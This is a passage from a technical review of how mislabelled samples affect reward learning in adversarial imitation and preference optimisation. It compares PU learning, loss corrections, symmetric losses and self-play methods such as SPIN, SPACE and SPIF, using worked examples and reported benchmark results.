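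The question is easy to settle in a simulator, where the true reward shows how many samples in the buffer are successes. Another test would be to set η to 0.3 and see whether the plateau moves to 0.3. Xu and Denil varied η, but for those runs they reported the discriminator's scores only on held-out expert and failed episodes.

### Raising η on a schedule

The obvious improvement is to adjust η as κ changes. Guo and colleagues tried a simple version with image generators, raising the assumed share of realistic images smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7 during training. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. The PU loss improved FID in 19 of 20 comparisons across five datasets and four kinds of generator. On a dataset of cat photos, the standard generator's FID fell from 46.1 to 16.9. All runs used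 one random seed, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

The schedule was not clearly responsible for the gains. On the cat photos, Guo and colleagues compared it with a faster increase, a constant 0.3 and a constant 0.5. The faster increase had the worst average result. The constant 0.5 started worst, as expected when few images are realistic, but finished best despite large fluctuations. This is weak evidence against tracking the share of realistic images, because both increasing schedules depended only on training time and nobody measured that share. A schedule that rises faster than the generator improves could easily do worse than a constant.

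### Estimating a moving class prior

Replacing the schedule with an estimate is difficult because the data do not determine the class prior. Suppose that 60% of a policy's samples look exactly like the expert's. Then κ could be 0.6, if failures never look like expert behaviour, or 0.2, if half of them do, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general argument that one can always lower the estimated share of positives and move the difference into the negative class.

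The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which means that the negative class is not itself a mixture containing the positive class. A survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), lists stronger assumptions, such as a known region of the data that contains only positives, and notes that they all imply irreducibility. When labels cover single steps, the expert-like steps in failed episodes usually violate irreducibility. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that even when irreducibility holds, the estimate can converge arbitrarily slowly. This is a serious drawback if the policy changes after every update.

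Impure demonstrations add a further condition. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) allows some labelled positives to be wrong, but assumes that they contain a larger share of true positives than the unlabelled data do. In imitation, κ must therefore stay below α. If κ reached α, the estimator would stop being valid and the reward would begin to favour failures.

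Research on class-prior shift fits reward models better because it lets the share of positives differ between training and use. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (2018) treats the new share as given, since estimating it requires data from the new setting. Nakajima and Sugiyama's *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (2021) avoids the class prior during training by learning the density ratio between the positives and the mixture, and uses the prior only later to set the classification threshold. A reward model has no threshold to set, and an ideal GAIL discriminator already learns the same ratio, so for imitation this approach reduces to GAIL.

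Mielniczuk and colleagues estimate the new share of positives directly, a problem they say researchers have rarely discussed. Their method needs one earlier dataset with a known share of positives. Samples from an untrained policy could serve as that dataset, because their share is close to zero. The formula then simplifies to representing each dataset by its average in a feature space and estimating κ as the fraction of the distance from the untrained policy to the demonstrations that the current policy has covered.

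The weakness of this method is that it assumes good samples and bad samples each keep the same distribution, so that only their proportions change. If the policy's failures turned into near misses and its average moved 60% of the way towards the expert's, the estimated proportion of good samples would be 0.6 even though every episode still failed. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) allows the distribution of good samples to change but still requires that of bad samples to stay the same, and both may change at once during policy training.

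A developer could instead have someone check a random sample of episodes. With 100 checked episodes at κ = 0.9, the estimate of κ would usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true value. This gives up the main advantage of PU learning, needing no labels for the policy's outputs, but the extra work is small if κ changes slowly.

Even a perfect estimate would leave too little information about failures late in training. According to the error bounds in Kiryo and colleagues, PU learning with unlimited unlabelled data is likely to beat ordinary training if the number of labelled negatives is below

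((1 − η)/η)² × number of positives

With 1,000 demonstrations, this threshold is 81,000 labelled failures at η = 0.1, 1,000 at η = 0.5 and about 12 at η = 0.9. These figures come from comparing upper bounds, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that once a policy succeeds nine times out of ten, a few dozen verified failures would be more useful than any number of unlabelled samples. This is one reason Oracle Filtering, which supplies whole batches of verified failures, is such a strong comparison.

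Another way to avoid estimating κ is to rank samples without deciding how many are good. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) treats a small language model's responses as unlabelled and one answer from a larger model as the known positive. The small model scores its own responses using that answer as a reference, and training moves its probabilities towards the resulting ranking. But the scores come from the model being trained, so its weaknesses can affect the reward as well as the responses.

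### Treating the demonstrations as unlabelled

PU learning on the policy's samples corrects the labels on those samples but still treats every demonstration as something to copy, which is a mistake when the demonstrations are of mixed quality. Wang, Du and Xu (*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2023) found that PU-GAIL, which adapts Guo and colleagues' method for imitation learning, did about as well as GAIL or worse on such data.

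Their own method, UID, reverses the roles by treating the demonstrations as the mixture and assuming that a share m of them resembles the policy's current behaviour. The discriminator subtracts that share and learns to reward what remains. An unskilled policy resembles the poor demonstrations, so the remainder is mostly good ones, and the policy in effect learns from these first.

The drawback appears once the policy is good, because it then resembles the good demonstrations, and subtracting those leaves the poor ones. In the two-outcome example with 80% good demonstrations, m = 0.7 and κ = 0.9, UID's ideal discriminator scores a success at 0.21 and a failure at 0.65. Failures start to score higher than successes when κ passes 0.8, as in GAIL. Wang and colleagues prove that the final policy matches the whole set of demonstrations, including the bad ones, and they present the gradual change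 of target as self-paced learning. For a developer who wants only the good behaviour, that change is a reason to stop training early.

UID beat GAIL in practice. Wang and colleagues ran it on three simulated locomotion tasks with two kinds of flawed demonstrations, and the improvement was statistically significant in four of the six cases. It also came first among five methods on a robot assembly task with ten human demonstrations, only three of which counted as optimal. During training, its discriminator became less accurate at recognising the optimal demonstrations, as the theory predicts. UID has the same theoretical end point as GAIL, so the gains seem to come from a better path through training.

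### Offline data, where the mixture stays fixed

PU learning fits offline imitation better, because the unlabelled samples there come from a stored dataset that the policy never adds to. The share of good samples is unknown but constant, so a single value of η can remain correct.

In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on a few demonstrations and thousands of unlabelled robot episodes, then used its scores to train a policy on the stored data. They set η to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the robot-arm episodes were successful. The PU loss still beat a plain classifier on three of the four arm tasks. On a sliding task, the return was 214 with the PU loss and 173 without it, compared with 312 for a policy trained on the true reward.

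Their PU loss had no clip. They limited overfitting instead with image augmentation and by training the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes. TRAIL's constraint on early frames worked about as well as the PU loss on some tasks, so it is again hard to separate the effect of correcting labels from that of regularisation in general.

In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) use PU learning only as a first pass. A PU discriminator scores every stored trajectory, and the lowest-scoring 80% become "safe" negatives for a second discriminator. They fixed η at 0.2 and found that the results were not sensitive to it. In one of their standard datasets, expert behaviour made up 200,000 of about 1.2 million steps, or 17%, so 0.2 was also close to the true share.

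The same method would not work for a policy that keeps improving. If 90% of its trajectories were successful, the lowest-scoring 80% would include at least seven successes for every failure, however well the first discriminator ranked them. A developer working offline can choose the cut-off once for a known kind of dataset, but in online training the right cut-off changes with κ, as the right η does.

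## Loss functions and corrections that tolerate wrong labels

Some methods can also handle bad demonstrations or an annotator's wrong choices, which PU learning on the policy's samples cannot. Loss correction requires the developer to know the error rates of both pools. Symmetric losses require neither rate, but their scores no longer estimate probabilities. Pseudo-labelling replaces suspicious labels with a classifier's guesses, so the classifier must already be right most of the time.

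### Loss correction with known error rates

In 2013, Natarajan and others showed that a reweighted loss can cancel the average effect of label flips if the developer knows the flip rates. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, derive the matching formula for two contaminated pools, which suits demonstrations and policy samples. As before, a sample with score g has loss ℓ(g) under a positive label and ℓ(−g) under a negative one. The corrected losses are

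demonstration: [(1 − κ)ℓ(g) − κℓ(−g)] / (α − κ)

policy sample: [αℓ(−g) − (1 − α)ℓ(g)] / (α − κ)

With enough data, the averages of these two losses add up to what clean labels would give.

Suppose the demonstrations are pure and κ = 0.9. Each policy sample's negative-label loss gets a weight of 10. Each demonstration keeps its ordinary positive-label loss, but the formula also subtracts 9 times its negative-label loss. Good samples contribute 9 of the 10 units of policy loss, so the subtraction leaves one unit from real failures. This formula is the PU subtraction divided by 1 − κ.

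Such large weights magnify a small error in κ. If the developer assumes 0.85 when the truth is 0.9, a third of a unit of negative-label loss on good samples remains. At a true κ of 0.5, an estimate of 0.45 would leave only 0.09. If the developer overestimates κ as 0.95, the weights become 20 and 19, and the formula subtracts more loss on good samples than the policy's data contain. With the logistic loss, a discriminator that can recognise good samples can then lower its training loss without limit by raising their scores. The weights also multiply random sampling error, even if the estimate of κ is exact.

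An improving policy produces batches with different contamination rates, and Scott and Zhang work out how to combine such batches when the rates are known. Their error bound is smallest when each batch's weight is proportional to its size times (α − κ)². For two equally large batches with pure demonstrations (α = 1), one at κ = 0.1 and one at κ = 0.9, the best weights are about 99% and 1%. Equal weights would make the bound about 4.6 times as large. However, these weights suit a reward model poorly, because it has to score the late samples, which get almost no weight. The formula also assumes that an early policy's failures look like those of a nearly expert one.

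### Losses that need no error rate

The correction is unnecessary with a symmetric loss, whose penalties for the two labels add up to a constant. The contaminated-risk identity shows that the right discriminator minimizes the uncorrected loss as long as κ is below α.

The sigmoid loss is a common choice. For a discriminator with output D = σ(g), this loss equals the mean absolute error, which is 1 − D for a positive label and D for a negative one. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is a compromise between the mean absolute error and ordinary cross-entropy. Its loss for a positive label is (1 − D^q)/q, which approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q falls to 0 and equals the mean absolute error at q = 1. For q between 0 and 1, the loss is bounded but only roughly symmetric. At q = 0.7, the losses for the two labels add up to between 1.10 and 1.43, depending on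 D.

A bounded loss has little slope where the discriminator strongly disagrees with a label. For a policy sample with a negative label and a score of 5, the slope that pushes the score down is 0.99 under the logistic loss and 0.007 under the sigmoid loss. The small slope helps a real success keep its high score despite a wrong label, but it does the same for a bad sample that the policy has found and the discriminator overrates. Refitting is supposed to correct the scores of such bad samples, so a bounded loss could make an error that the policy exploits last longer.

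In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several losses on a toy task. They trained a reward model to give the larger of two handwritten digits the higher score. The table shows its accuracy in per cent when they flipped a share of the 10,000 training labels at random.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
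|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged, 1 − g | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The unhinged, ramp and sigmoid losses are all symmetric, but the unhinged loss did worst on the original labels. Tangkaratt and colleagues saw something similar in imitation learning, where GAIL with the unhinged loss did very poorly on two of four locomotion tasks even though every demonstration was good. They suspect this happens because the loss has no lower bound, which lets the classifier's scores become extreme. Symmetry guarantees that the ideal discriminator is the right one, but training may not get close to it.

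With a symmetric loss, the ideal score shows only which of the two densities is larger, not their ratio. The size of a reward such as log D − log(1 − D), which is the raw score, therefore depends on regularisation and training time.

This matters most when the developer wants to match a distribution. In the story-writing example, a discriminator trained with cross-entropy gives ominous stories a lower score than others, and the gap closes as the model's share of them approaches the human share. An ideal discriminator trained with a symmetric loss would give every ominous story the minimum score until such stories became rarer than in the human set, and the maximum score after that.

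Nishimori and colleagues argue that ranking is enough for a different goal, raising the true reward. They prove that if a learned reward orders all responses correctly, the best policy under that reward and a KL penalty has a higher true reward than the starting policy. The guarantee is weak, because a learned reward that gives the best response 1.00 and the worst 0.99 can meet this condition but would hardly change the policy. The proof also assumes unlimited data and errors that don't depend on the content of the responses.

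### Pseudo-labels and RIL-Co

A classifier's own scores can also show which labels look wrong. AGILE used them to discard probable successes from the negatives. RIL-Co, from Tangkaratt and colleagues, uses them to find bad demonstrations and adds these to the negatives to dilute the policy's mislabelled successes, which should help according to the theory.

The obvious danger is that a classifier trained on its own guesses becomes more confident in its mistakes. RIL-Co therefore splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains two classifiers, g₁ and g₂, which exchange labels. Each round goes as follows:

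1. The policy collects 640 state-action samples, and RIL-Co labels all of them negative.
2. g₂ scores 640 samples from the second half of the demonstrations. RIL-Co takes 128 with the lowest scores, all below zero, as extra negatives for g₁.
3. g₁ scores samples from the first half in the same way, which supplies extra negatives for g₂.
4. Each classifier trains on its own half of the demonstrations as positives, and on the policy's samples and the exchanged samples as negatives. With λ = 0.5, the two groups of negatives have equal weight.
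5. The policy trains on the reward ℓ(−g₁), which lies between 0 and 1.

The loss ℓ is the average of the sigmoid loss and a logistic loss rescaled to be symmetric. A model trained with this average is less likely to underfit than one trained with either loss alone.

The exchange does not fully remove the circularity, because g₂ selects bad samples from the same half of the demonstrations that it trains on as positives. To select a sample, it has to score it below zero despite the positive label. If g₂ memorised its half, it would score no samples below zero and have none to pass on. Tangkaratt and colleagues use a gradient penalty on both classifiers, which makes memorisation harder.

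The experiments tested RIL-Co on four simulated locomotion tasks with 10,000 expert samples and up to 7,500 samples from weaker policies. At the highest nominal noise rate, 0.4, about 43% of the demonstration data were bad. RIL-Co performed best at nominal rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while GAIL got worse as bad demonstrations were added. The two were comparable at 0 and 0.1, though GAIL tended to do better with only expert data.

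The batch sizes may explain this. At 43% bad data, a draw of 640 demonstration samples contains about 274 bad ones, so a decent classifier can easily find 128. At the 0.1 setting, the draw contains only about 58, so more than half of a full set of 128 extra negatives would be expert samples. With perfect demonstrations, every extra negative would be mislabelled. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest starting at λ = 0 and raising it to 0.5 during training. This schedule also makes sense for the policy's samples, since few of them are mislabelled at the start, but the paper does not test it.

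RIL-Co's robustness depended on combining its parts. GAIL with RIL-Co's loss but no pseudo-labels did worse. The theory predicts this, because a symmetric loss alone cannot stop the reward from reversing once κ passes α. RIL-Co also did worse when it used the logistic loss or when a single classifier labelled its own data.

Strong assumptions about the errors worked less well. VILD, an earlier method, treats bad demonstrations as expert actions with added Gaussian noise. It did poorly at a noise rate of 0.1 when the bad demonstrations came from weaker policies, but did well when the researchers generated them with Gaussian noise.

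### Rating the demonstrations in PN-GAIL

RIL-Co assumes that most demonstrations are good. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption but requires ratings for some demonstrations. A rating r is the probability that a state-action sample is good. The main experiments provide ratings for 20% of the samples, and a classifier predicts the rest. Each demonstration sample counts as a positive with weight r and as a negative with weight 1 − r. Every policy sample still counts as a negative.

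If p and q are the densities of a sample under the demonstrations and the policy, the ideal discriminator is

D = rp / (p + q)

In the two-outcome example with 80% good demonstrations and accurate ratings, PN-GAIL always gives a failure a reward of 0. A success gets log(1 + 0.8/κ), the same as under GAIL. The ratings therefore prevent the reversal but do not correct for mislabelled successes. With perfect demonstrations, PN-GAIL is identical to GAIL.

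Counting poor demonstrations as negatives also corrects a flaw in an earlier method, 2IWIL, which used ratings only to weight the positives. Suppose demonstrators choose an action rated 0.2 five times as often as one rated 0.8, and the policy chooses each half the time. The ideal 2IWIL rewards are 0.75 for the poor action and 0.64 for the good one, because the poor action's frequency outweighs its low rating. PN-GAIL correctly gives the poor action a lower reward than the good one, 0.13 against 0.22.

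PN-GAIL earned the highest returns of five methods on six control tasks. On a pendulum task where 80% of the demonstrations came from a mediocre policy, its performance was close to optimal, while the other methods failed. But the pendulum ratings came from the true reward, which is unavailable in ordinary imitation learning. Liu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by adding random errors to the ratings, and found that performance remained satisfactory. On a four-legged walking task, reducing the share of rated demonstrations from 20% to 1% also did little harm. Human raters might make more systematic mistakes, such as preferring a gait that looks smooth but is slow.

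### Carrying the corrections over to preferences

The same ideas apply when an annotator picks the better of two responses. Let Δ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the usual Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(Δ). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model of RLHF and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Its reward for a response is a constant times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. A robust loss written in terms of Δ can therefore train either a reward model or a DPO policy.

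*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every comparison has the same known probability ε of being flipped. It compares label smoothing (conservative DPO) with its own robust DPO, the loss correction for equal flip rates. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third loss, called URM for reward models and UDPO for direct training. The last column of the table gives the ideal Δ when one response is certainly better, 20% of the labels are wrong and the developer sets ε = 0.2.

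| Loss | Formula | Ideal Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(Δ) | 1.39 |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ) | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε) | No upper limit |
| URM and UDPO | −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)], up to a constant | No upper limit |
| Sigmoid | σ(−Δ) | No upper limit |

With clean labels, the ideal Δ would also have no upper limit. Label smoothing moves Δ further from that ideal, so it limits overconfidence but does not correct for the flipped labels. Robust DPO does correct for them, but it uses larger weights. At ε = 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2, and the paper's error bound implies that training requires 25 times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels.

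Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also considered the URM formula but rejected it as biased. The disagreement is partly about what "unbiased" means. They call a loss unbiased if its average over flipped labels equals the clean loss, which is true of robust DPO but not of URM. Wang and colleagues use the word to mean that training on flipped labels has the same best solution as training on clean ones.

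Robust DPO and URM differ in practice when the developer guesses ε too high. Robust DPO's loss then has no lower bound, as with an overestimated κ. URM still has the right solution as long as one response in each pair is certainly better, so the developer needs only an upper bound on the flip rate. That would be valuable if the rate drifts during training. When people genuinely disagree, a high ε erases the degree of preference. At ε = 0.4, the ideal Δ is unbounded whether 61% or 99% of annotators agree on a pair.

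Wang and colleagues tested reward models by generating 20 responses to each prompt, keeping the highest-scoring one, and asking GPT-5 to compare it with an ordinary response. They used two datasets, each with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped on top of any existing errors. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the average win rate was 75.5% for the ordinary loss, 75.7% for both label smoothing and the robust correction, and 79.4% for URM. Most of URM's gain came from the summarisation dataset. On the dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, URM scored 72.6% and the robust correction 72.4%.

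Studies disagree on how much robust DPO helps. With 40% of labels flipped in dialogue data, Wang and colleagues report a win rate of 84.4% for robust DPO, against 69.8% for ordinary DPO. Nishimori and colleagues used data from the same source and a different three-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave robust DPO the true flip rate and found a win rate of 79.7%, against 79.6% for ordinary DPO. Flipped labels hurt ordinary DPO much less in their set-up, perhaps because they trained for one epoch on only 20,000 comparisons. Their sigmoid loss reached 82.1%, and on a second dataset it scored 60.7%, against 55.5% for ordinary DPO.

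Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the responses, the probabilities the model assigns to them and the difference between their rewards. Its method, FA-DPO, uses these estimates in the URM formula and alternates between updating the estimator and the policy. If a pair's estimated ε exceeds 0.5, training reverses its label.

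With 40% of the labels flipped, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO picked the better response 78.9% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the best competing method. These flips were unusually easy to detect, because they were generated by a simple formula based on the same kinds of features that the estimator uses. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by giving the estimator only the length features. When they added no flips, leaving only the errors already in the data, a one-billion-parameter model gained 2.3 points of accuracy on one dataset and 0.4 on another, and win rates hardly changed.

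FA-DPO has the same risk as pseudo-labelling, since it relies partly on the policy's own scores to choose which labels to reverse. The proof that the estimator converges assumes a policy that already predicts preferences correctly. Without a warm-up phase for the estimator, accuracy in one test fell from 98.6% to 85.0%.

Purely random errors may need no special loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on graded preferences after replacing half of the labels with random ones. The model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response. Guessing would score 0.5.

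The losses with a single error rate ε all require ε to be below one half. A scheme that always prefers the demonstration violates this condition, because its labels are wrong 100% of the time when the policy's response is better. Nishimori and colleagues show that one-sided errors can be treated as symmetric ones, but their proof also requires the error rate on each side to be below one half.

### Error rates that change during training

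Most of these methods have been tested only at fixed error rates, as the table shows.

| Method | What the developer must know | Error rates tested | Did the rate change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIL-Co | That most demonstrations are good | 0–40% bad demonstrations (nominal) | Fixed for demonstrations; κ could change, but was not measured |
| PN-GAIL | Ratings for some demonstrations | Mixed-quality demonstrations, 80% mediocre on one task | Fixed for demonstrations; κ could change, but was not measured |
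| Label smoothing and robust DPO | The flip rate | 0–40% added flips | No |
| Sigmoid loss for preferences | That errors are a minority | 0–40% added flips | No |
| URM and UDPO | An upper limit on the flip rate | 0–40% added flips | No |
| FA-DPO | Features that predict errors | 0–40% added flips | No, although its estimates did |

The preference experiments all used a fixed dataset, so an improving policy could not change the labels. RIL-Co and PN-GAIL trained on fresh policy samples, and their good results show that some correction for bad demonstrations can still work as the policy improves. These results don't show how well either method works at a given κ.

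*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with labels that go out of date. It trains an agent to discover skills without an external reward or an expert. Before each episode, the agent draws a random vector z that specifies the skill to perform. A learned map φ places states in an abstract space, and the agent earns reward for moving through that space in the direction z. The replay buffer stores each episode with its z as the label. As φ changes, the same movement points in a new direction in the abstract space, so the stored label no longer describes it.

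Their method, GenDa, recomputes the label from the episode's first and last states:

new z = direction from φ(first state) to φ(last state)

GenDa uses a slowly updated copy of φ for stability. Relabelling could cause φ to collapse, giving every episode the same direction and so fitting all the new labels trivially. GenDa therefore penalizes similar directions among the episodes in a batch. It covered more of the state space or more tasks than four earlier methods in every environment tested, though the full system also changes what the policy observes.

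A developer could similarly rescore old policy samples with the latest reward model, as RIL-Co already does for demonstrations when it picks new pseudo-negatives each round. But in GenDa, φ defines what a skill means, so a label from the current φ is correct by definition. A reward model does not define success at lifting a cube or fixing a program, so rescoring old samples would make their labels consistent with its current scores, including its mistakes.

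## Language models trained to match demonstrations: self-play and adversarial distillation

Adversarial imitation on text always labels the reference answer as better than the model's own answer. A capable chat model often writes an answer as good as the reference, so such mislabelling should be common. But two good answers to the same question rarely share their wording, so a discriminator can usually tell them apart even when neither is better.

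### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed SPIN, which has no separate reward model. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, and repeats three steps:

1. The current model, p_old, writes an answer y′ to each prompt x.
2. SPIN trains a new model, p_new, to prefer the reference answer y to y′.
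3. The new model replaces the old one.

The reward for an answer is

r(y) = λ log[p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)]

so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The loss is −log σ(r(y) − r(y′)). This is the DPO loss with a label of origin in place of an annotator's choice. The policy is its own reward model, so a wrong label acts directly on the probability of a good answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each round gives

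p_new ∝ p_old × (p_ref / p_old)^(1/λ)

where p_ref is the distribution of the reference answers. The ideal reward is therefore log(p_ref/p_old) plus a constant, the same log density ratio that a GAIL discriminator estimates.

Chen and colleagues used SPIN to train Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 prompts from the UltraChat dataset. They call the references human-annotated, although they also say that OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat dialogues. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1 point together. Training for more epochs on the first round's answers did not match the gain from a second round with new answers. They also note that a fixed set of references limits how good the model can become.

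### When the two answers coincide

If the model's answer is identical to the reference, r(y) and r(y′) are equal for any new model. Their difference is 0, the loss is always log 2 (about 0.69), and the pair has no effect on training. If this happened on every prompt, all models would be equally good solutions. Two later papers attribute unstable training in SPIN to this.

However, the logistic loss used in the SPIN experiments still depends on the new model's rewards when the two distributions match. Suppose that answers a and b are equally likely under both the references and the model. The pair with a as the reference and b as the model's answer then comes up as often as the reverse. If the new model's reward for a exceeds its reward for b by 2, the loss is 0.13 on the first pair and 2.13 on the second. The average is 1.13, compared with 0.69 if the model is left unchanged, so the loss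 penalizes the change. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' theorem that a model that matches the references is already at a minimum. Under a linear loss, the two pairs would cancel exactly and the objective would be constant at a match.

A real dataset may contain only one of the two pairs. The model can then reduce its loss to 0.13 by memorising which answer was the reference, even though neither answer is better. This is the text equivalent of a discriminator overfitting to mislabelled successes.

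Measurements of SPIN in training also suggest that the gap between the two rewards gets too large, at least early on. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plotted the rewards during the first round. Both fell, meaning that both kinds of answer became less likely than before, and the gap grew only because the reward for the model's answers fell faster than the reward for the references. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of SPIN's gradient started near 10⁴ and soon fell to around 10⁻⁴. The logistic loss produces this pattern when it separates pairs easily, because its slope at a reward gap of 10 is only about 0.00005. The gap might still close in later rounds, but open-ended answers from a seven-billion-parameter model are unlikely to become identical to the references.

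### Three replacements for the SPIN objective

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, proposed T-SPIN, which adds a fixed anchor. The initial model answers every prompt once, and these answers, y₀, stay in the training data for good. The loss has two terms:

−log σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − β log σ(s(y′) − s(y₀))

Here s(y) is α log p_new(y | x), so T-SPIN also drops the comparison with the old model. The experiments use α = 1 and, after the first round, β = 0.1. If the model's answers become identical to the references, the first term is constant but the second still has a nonzero gradient.

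As the model improves, one term's label, "the reference beats the model's answer", is wrong more often, while the anchor term's label, "the model's answer beats its initial answer", is wrong less often. The anchor term's label assumes that the model has improved, so if training has made some answers worse, the term reinforces them. The anchor term also keeps changing the model after it matches the references, so training no longer naturally stops at a match.

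SPACE takes a different route and scores each answer separately. With equal numbers of reference and model answers, its loss is

−log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′))

where r is the SPIN reward with λ = 1. This is the binary cross-entropy of an ordinary GAIL discriminator. If the two answers coincide, the loss is lowest at r = 0, which leaves the answer's probability where it was. Under noisy-label theory, the same charge for confident scores on contaminated samples weakens the reward. Here it is useful, because the aim is to match the references and a matched model should stay put. The paper proves that SPACE remains at the reference distribution once it gets there.

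The table shows average benchmark scores in per cent from the two papers, which used different models and different sets of ten tasks.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN without the anchor | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
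| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

In both papers, SPIN peaks in the third round and then drops by less than a point, while the methods proposed to replace it keep improving. The anchor accounts for 1.68 of T-SPIN's final lead of 2.85 points over SPIN. Dropping the old model from the reward accounts for the rest, and was enough on its own to prevent the late decline. The vanishing gap therefore explains at most part of that decline.

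Li and colleagues come closest to describing the problem as label noise. They point out that on some prompts the model's answer may be as good as the reference or better, which makes the preference ambiguous or wrong, and that the implicit reward can then overfit to such pairs. They treat self-play as adversarial imitation with a penalty on the reward, and show that SPIN's penalty places no effective limit on the reward's size. Their own method, SPIF, uses a chi-squared regulariser, which charges for the squared reward on both kinds of answer. If p and q are the densities of an answer under the references and the model, the ideal reward maximises

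(p − q)r − (c/2)(p + q)r²

Setting the derivative to zero gives r = (p − q) / (c(p + q)), which lies between −1/c and 1/c. In practice, SPIF fits the rewards by least squares, with a target of 1/c for references and −1/c for the model's answers.

This formula equals (2D − 1)/c, where D is the ideal GAIL discriminator's output. In the two-outcome example with pure demonstrations and c = 2, the reward gap between success and failure falls from 0.95 at κ = 0.05 to 0.51 at κ = 0.95, a 46% drop compared with 76% for the usual GAIL reward. The bound also limits how much a single mislabelled answer can affect the model, but it does not correct the label.

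Li and colleagues tested SPIF on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The averages after three rounds are:

| Model | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

The three self-play methods rank in the same order for every model, but the differences are small, and SPIN does no better than supervised fine-tuning. In a longer run, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third round. These results support a bounded reward, but they don't show that wrong labels caused SPIN's trouble, because a bound would also help against overfitting. A more direct test would be to have a judge compare each pair, discard the pairs where the model's answer wins, and see whether SPIN still needs the regulariser.

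### A discriminator between teacher and student

Adversarial distillation returns to using a separate network for the reward. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposed generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a policy, the student, to copy a teacher model that is available only through its text. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score, and it trains with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. GRPO then trains the student on those scores. Both networks first go through a warm-up epoch, in which the student imitates the teacher's answers directly and the discriminator learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's.

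With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and 200,000 prompts, GAD beat supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers for all five students. GPT-4o graded the models' answers against reference answers it had written itself, with 50 meaning parity. On held-out prompts from the training source, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher.

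The student therefore ended slightly above the teacher by this measure, as it did on the other three test sets. If the grades are right, the student's answer was at least as good as the teacher's on many prompts, yet every training label marked the teacher's answer as better. The student did well despite a high rate of labels that were wrong about quality.

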